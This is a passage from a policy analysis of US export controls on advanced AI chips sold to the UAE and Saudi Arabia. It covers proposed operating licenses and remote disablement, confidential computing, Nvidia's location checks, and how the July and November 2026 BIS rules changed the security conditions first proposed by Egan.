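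A host government could also try to defeat the licenses. It would have the building, the chips and plenty of time. Both CNAS papers acknowledge that commercial security features do not usually protect against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that such an attacker might extract the secret keys that location checks depend on. They propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead, a method that was up to 100 percent accurate in small tests.

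Imperfect protection can still be useful. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri point out that an enclosure can deter tampering if opening it is expensive or risks destroying the chip. The protection is much stronger if an attacker has to repeat the work on every chip, because unlocking a million of them might then cost more than they were worth. If one success unlocked them all, the license would offer little protection after the first few weeks.

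Some designs would respond to a break-in by erasing encryption keys and model weights, or by permanently disabling the chip. Erasing the weights may be the most valuable response. But O'Gara and colleagues note that enclosures can hinder repairs and cooling, and that even rare false alarms would disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips.

None of these features protects an operator from coercion. A host government can threaten to cut the electricity even if it cannot use the chips itself, so an operating license does not weaken the threat.

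### A switch in Washington

Operating licenses would let the United States keep the control over chips that it now loses when they are delivered. If Washington decided on renewals, it could threaten to shut down an Emirati data center in a dispute over oil, arms or China, just as the Emirati government could threaten to cut off electricity to an American one. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would refuse to accept.

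Fist, Burga and Chilukuri anticipated this, writing that offline licensing does not imply the ability to shut chips down at will and that they do not advocate such an ability. The distinction is real but limited, because a customer whose 30-day license is not renewed has at most a month's warning before the chips stop. Longer licenses would reassure buyers, but they would also give a government that seized the site more computing power.

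They suggest that issuing a license could require agreement from several parties, including governments and companies. If every party had to approve each renewal, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. If renewal needed only a majority, Washington could not cut off Abu Dhabi by itself, but it would also need other votes to stop a seized data center. Ansari says nobody has designed such a system in detail.

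Buyers were already uneasy about depending on the United States. Egan reports that Gulf states are seeking "sovereign compute" to avoid relying too heavily on American suppliers or policies. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that even a location requirement could damage trust in American technology if Congress designs it badly. An off-switch would give buyers a much stronger reason for distrust. It would not immediately send them to China, but it would make a Chinese or domestic alternative more attractive once one existed.

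### Confidential computing

Egan proposes confidential computing to address worries about sovereignty. Encryption normally protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing confines that step to a secure area of the hardware, so the cloud company cannot read its customer's data even while processing it. Egan gives the example of the sovereign cloud that Microsoft and the Emirati company Core42 are developing for the Abu Dhabi government. She adds that Chinese providers could not match this assurance, because Beijing can oblige them to share data with its intelligence agencies.

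This would help a government that fears American surveillance but not one that fears losing access, since a chip can keep its data secret and still stop working when its license expires. The same trusted execution environment that hides a customer's data can also produce the reports a regulator would use to make a licensing decision.

Confidential computing could also protect an American company's model weights from the host government. But according to Fist, Burga and Chilukuri, the version on Nvidia's H100 chips could not protect against an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Nvidia described sophisticated physical attacks as outside the scope of that protection.

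### Legislation and Nvidia's own checks in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorized locations, but it does not prescribe a method. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that it forbids kill switches. But under the wording the paper quotes, the law does not *require* features "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism," which would leave companies free to add them. The bill is about diversion and would do little about a seized data center.

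Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this," though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. In mid-November, the bill was one of three chip-security measures under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill.

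China had objected long before that. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and pointed to American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. This suggests that merely proposing such features can make a foreign government suspicious of chips already on sale.

Nvidia has since moved toward location checks. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. A year later it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of its products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). That makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible,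 at least with cooperative customers. But Nvidia would supply the tool that checks its own buyers. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen recommend that an independent organization certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The new requirement may cover G42's cloud business, but it does not cover American companies, which are due to receive most of the UAE's chips.

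## The conditions proposed for the Emirati and Saudi projects, and what became of them

When Egan published her report in July 2025, Washington and Abu Dhabi had not settled the security terms of their deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of U.S. technology," and Egan set out what those guarantees would have to include. She names no technical standards, quantities or deadlines, apart from pointing to the AI Diffusion Rule as a starting point.

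### What Egan asked of the UAE

Egan wants strong cybersecurity and physical security because the data centers will hold valuable intellectual property, including model weights. Some protection already existed in 2025. Georgia Adamson of CSIS, who had visited an Emirati data center, told The Cipher Brief that the controls were robust in many ways and that many of these sites do not admit Chinese nationals. She added that Washington had to be sure the Commerce Department could monitor such controls.

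To keep Chinese companies from renting the chips, Egan calls for "robust" know-your-customer rules.

To prevent smuggling, she asks for "technical and nontechnical mechanisms," such as inspections and chips that can report their approximate location. She also suggests allowing a country to buy more chips if it accepts better verification.

Egan would work out the details by building on the security requirements in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. In effect, she would keep the rule's offer of more chips in return for better security without bringing back its worldwide caps.

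Egan's last proposal is for joint data center projects in poorer countries. Her template is the $1 billion geothermal-powered site that Microsoft and G42 had announced in Kenya. American companies hesitate to make large, slow investments in such countries, while the UAE has capital, construction experience and connections. In return for contributing these, the UAE would get its chips faster. Governance like that of the Microsoft–G42 deal would protect intellectual property and keep the computing power for local users rather than China. But that agreement is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works.

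Egan's conditions are mostly about China and theft. They do not restrict what the Emirati government may do with its own chips, although Adamson raised the country's record of surveillance and human rights abuses in the same set of interviews. Egan thought it unrealistic to make democracy a condition of a deal and preferred to look for where the two countries' interests align.

### Why renting worried her more than smuggling

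Egan told The Cipher Brief that inspections and location tracking could manage smuggling "pretty well," but she was more concerned about cloud access. Inspectors can notice that a smuggled chip is missing, but a chip misused through the cloud never leaves the data center, so the only evidence may be in the operator's customer records.

Those records can mislead, because a shell company could fool a cloud provider, as one fooled TSMC into making chips for Huawei. Egan compared vetting cloud customers to banking, where the law requires banks to know their customers so that they can spot money laundering. Cloud providers had no comparable duty in 2025, even in the United States. She thought it would be much harder to ensure that companies in another country did the checks properly.

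Adequate and well-enforced safeguards would therefore be "very difficult but not impossible," in her words, and would take a lot of government money and attention. BIS was poorly placed to provide either, because its licensing workload had doubled in a decade, according to Egan's report, and its staff still used computer systems from the early 2000s.

The problem is probably easier to solve for the largest rentals than this suggests. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Few customers rent on that scale, and an operator has good commercial reasons to find out who they are. Smaller rentals are much harder to police but less useful for frontier training, Egan's main concern.

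### The advice on Saudi Arabia

Egan asks less of Saudi Arabia. She writes that the US and Saudi governments still need to negotiate how much compute the kingdom should get and under what safeguards. She calls Chinese access through Saudi Arabia a "key security concern" but does not require the kingdom to break with Huawei in order to receive American chips.

Instead, she emphasizes talent, applications and technical knowledge, which suit a kingdom where two-thirds of the more than 36 million people are under 30. The United States can offer exchanges and useful software without exporting chips. This fits her wider argument that countries with access to good AI applications have less reason to build their own frontier compute.

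Saudi behavior has since given this advice some support. Even before the war with Iran, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications over training new models, according to Just Security, and the state oil company Aramco is working with IBM on industrial uses of AI. But Humain has kept its plans for very large data centers, so the kingdom is still interested in chips.

### The licenses of November 2025

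The first approvals were close to what Egan had recommended. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements." The licenses also limited remote access from China, according to Just Security.

The quantities were modest compared with the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had sought and the 600,000 over three years that Humain had spoken of. Humain received at least some of its chips in December. G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size by the time the rules changed in July 2026.

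The Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. The approvals also followed Sheikh Tahnoon's purchase of a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. This sequence makes it harder to trust that officials set the terms on security grounds alone, though it does not prove that the stake influenced the licenses.

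### What the July 2026 rule changed

On July 10, 2026, the United States moved the UAE into a favored export group. Just Security described the result as "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology for the Emirati government and G42. Lawyers read the change more narrowly. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) states that the rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the UAE." Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* says the new exceptions depend on BIS approving each recipient by name.

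The text of the rule, BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), explains the disagreement. American export law sorts countries into groups. The UAE left two groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles (D:3 and D:4) and joined A:5, which includes many close allies. Normally, this would have ended the license requirement for AI chips, because BIS was enforcing it only for certain D groups and for companies with headquarters or parents in China and similar countries. But BIS wrote in a special clause that keeps the requirement for the UAE, except where the recipient and all end users are on an approved list:

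- Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify under this heading.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The lawyers are right about the form of the rule, which matters for smuggling because small Emirati resellers still need a license. But the list of exempt companies includes the main intended users of the Abu Dhabi campus, and for them *Just Security* is closer to the truth. These companies no longer need the export licenses that contained the earlier conditions, and the rule sets no cybersecurity standard, know-your-customer duty or quantity limit for their chips.

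The requirement that "all end users" be approved also does not clearly solve the problem of remote access. BIS concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. On that view, Microsoft would be the end user of a chip in Abu Dhabi, no matter who rented time on it.

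The April deadline leaves Washington some influence over G42. BIS expects G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, but Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The binding text is stricter than BIS's explanation, because it ends the approval on that date regardless of who owns G42, unless BIS issues a further notice. American ownership would give Washington more oversight of the company, but the data centers would remain under Emirati jurisdiction.

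The rule goes furthest beyond Egan's plan in approving the Emirati armed forces with no end date. The plan dealt with commercial data centers and joint ventures.

### The case for the rule

BIS defends the change mainly as recognition of an ally. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. A Reuters report, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), adds that the change creates revenue opportunities for American companies, particularly in technology.

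There is also a security argument. According to BIS, the UAE leads its region in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and an American export control officer stationed there works with local authorities to stop diversion. Commercial applicants for the approved list face a case-by-case review of their compliance record, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Morgan Lewis reports that some Emirati companies have already built special compliance systems to meet the American security requirements attached to earlier approvals, and expects these systems to shape what the United States requires of others.

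Those systems may well stay in place after the formal conditions end, because G42 wants its approval renewed and its American partners have models to protect. But a company that follows a standard voluntarily can relax it. Administrative burden is a weak reason for dropping the licenses, since BIS expected the whole rule, which also covers military and industrial goods, to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year.

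BIS's best answer to Egan's worry that the Gulf might overtake the United States is the UAE's renewed promise to match its data centers with investment in American ones. If G42 built a gigawatt in the United States for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, those projects could not narrow the American lead. However, the rule does not make its chip approvals conditional on this promise, so BIS would have to enforce it by other means, such as refusing to renew G42's status.

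Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. Egan had advised Washington to use its leverage while the Gulf had no other good supplier. In July 2026, Washington gave up much of that leverage, apparently in return for pledges the UAE had already made and help in a war.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Four months later, BIS restored one of the missing safeguards for every country with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license when they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Data centers must look into their customers'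 direct and indirect owners.

The rule appears to cover the Emirati sites, including those of approved companies. It applies to data centers "wherever located," and BIS placed it in part 744 of the export regulations. Under the July rule, approval in the UAE "does not overcome" the license requirements in that part. Microsoft or G42 can therefore still import chips without a license for most customers, but would need one to serve a large Chinese developer. If a site takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license then.

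The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, or fewer of the newer Blackwell chips. That is less than half a percent of the chips in xAI's 200,000-chip cluster. A Chinese company could still run or adapt models below the limit, but could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centers count as one. The UAE plans to spread the Abu Dhabi campus over several sites, but they would fall under a single limit if they shared workloads.

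This is close to the know-your-customer regime Egan wanted, but several weaknesses remain:

- The license requirement depends on "knowledge." In export law this includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator cannot simply ignore warning signs, but a well-disguised shell company could still get through.
- BIS will consider license applications case by case, so large Chinese customers do not face an automatic refusal.
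- Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt. They can run on the same chips as other AI models. If confidential computing hides a customer's work from the operator, the operator may struggle to tell an exempt use from a forbidden one.

Enforcement in the Gulf still depends on people outside the United States, as Egan feared. But BIS now plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may downgrade their export status. A downgrade could take away what the UAE gained in July.

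Data centers that already provided large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. The rule is open for public comment until January 19, and BIS could still revise it. Its effect on actual rentals in Abu Dhabi will not be clear before then.

The same rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, and with it the standards Egan had proposed as a baseline. It also removed the export classification for model weights. BIS had never enforced either, so the immediate effect is small, but officials who wanted common security standards for Gulf data centers would now have to write new ones.

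### Where this leaves Saudi Arabia and Kenya

Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's upgrade and remains in group D:4. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored the earlier license requirements for that group. Commerce can therefore still set limits and security terms for each Saudi order, much as Egan advised. The requirement also applies to American operators, so Amazon needs a license to send chips to its planned "AI Zone" with Humain, though not to its own data center in the UAE.

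That difference may not last. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for similar treatment, and Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to serve as the template. If Washington copied that rule for Saudi Arabia without adding conditions, it would give up its licensing power over a country that openly works with Huawei.

Kenya is not in any of the groups for which BIS requires a license, and it is not one of the five countries that the November rule added because of diversion risks. A joint data center there would therefore not need a license unless Chinese companies were involved. Washington could attach Egan's governance terms to a license, but without one it would have to negotiate them separately or leave them to Microsoft and G42.

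| Condition | Risk it answers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and physical security standards | Theft of AI models | Part of the November 2025 licenses; absent from the July rule for approved recipients in the UAE |
| Know-your-customer rules | Chinese companies renting chips, perhaps through shell companies | In force since November 19 for large amounts of compute, including in the UAE |
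| Technical and other checks against diversion | Smuggling to China | Unapproved Emirati buyers still need licenses; the July rule requires no location checks |
| AI Diffusion Rule standards as a baseline | Weak security terms | Formally withdrawn in November |
| Safeguards for the American lead in compute | A Gulf partner that no longer needs the United States | No limit on chips for approved recipients; the UAE has renewed its promise of matching investment |
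| Joint projects abroad under agreed governance | Chinese use of compute in poorer countries | No general license requirement for Kenya through which to impose terms |
| Negotiated access levels for Saudi Arabia | Chinese access through the kingdom | Chip exports still need licenses, so Commerce can set terms |
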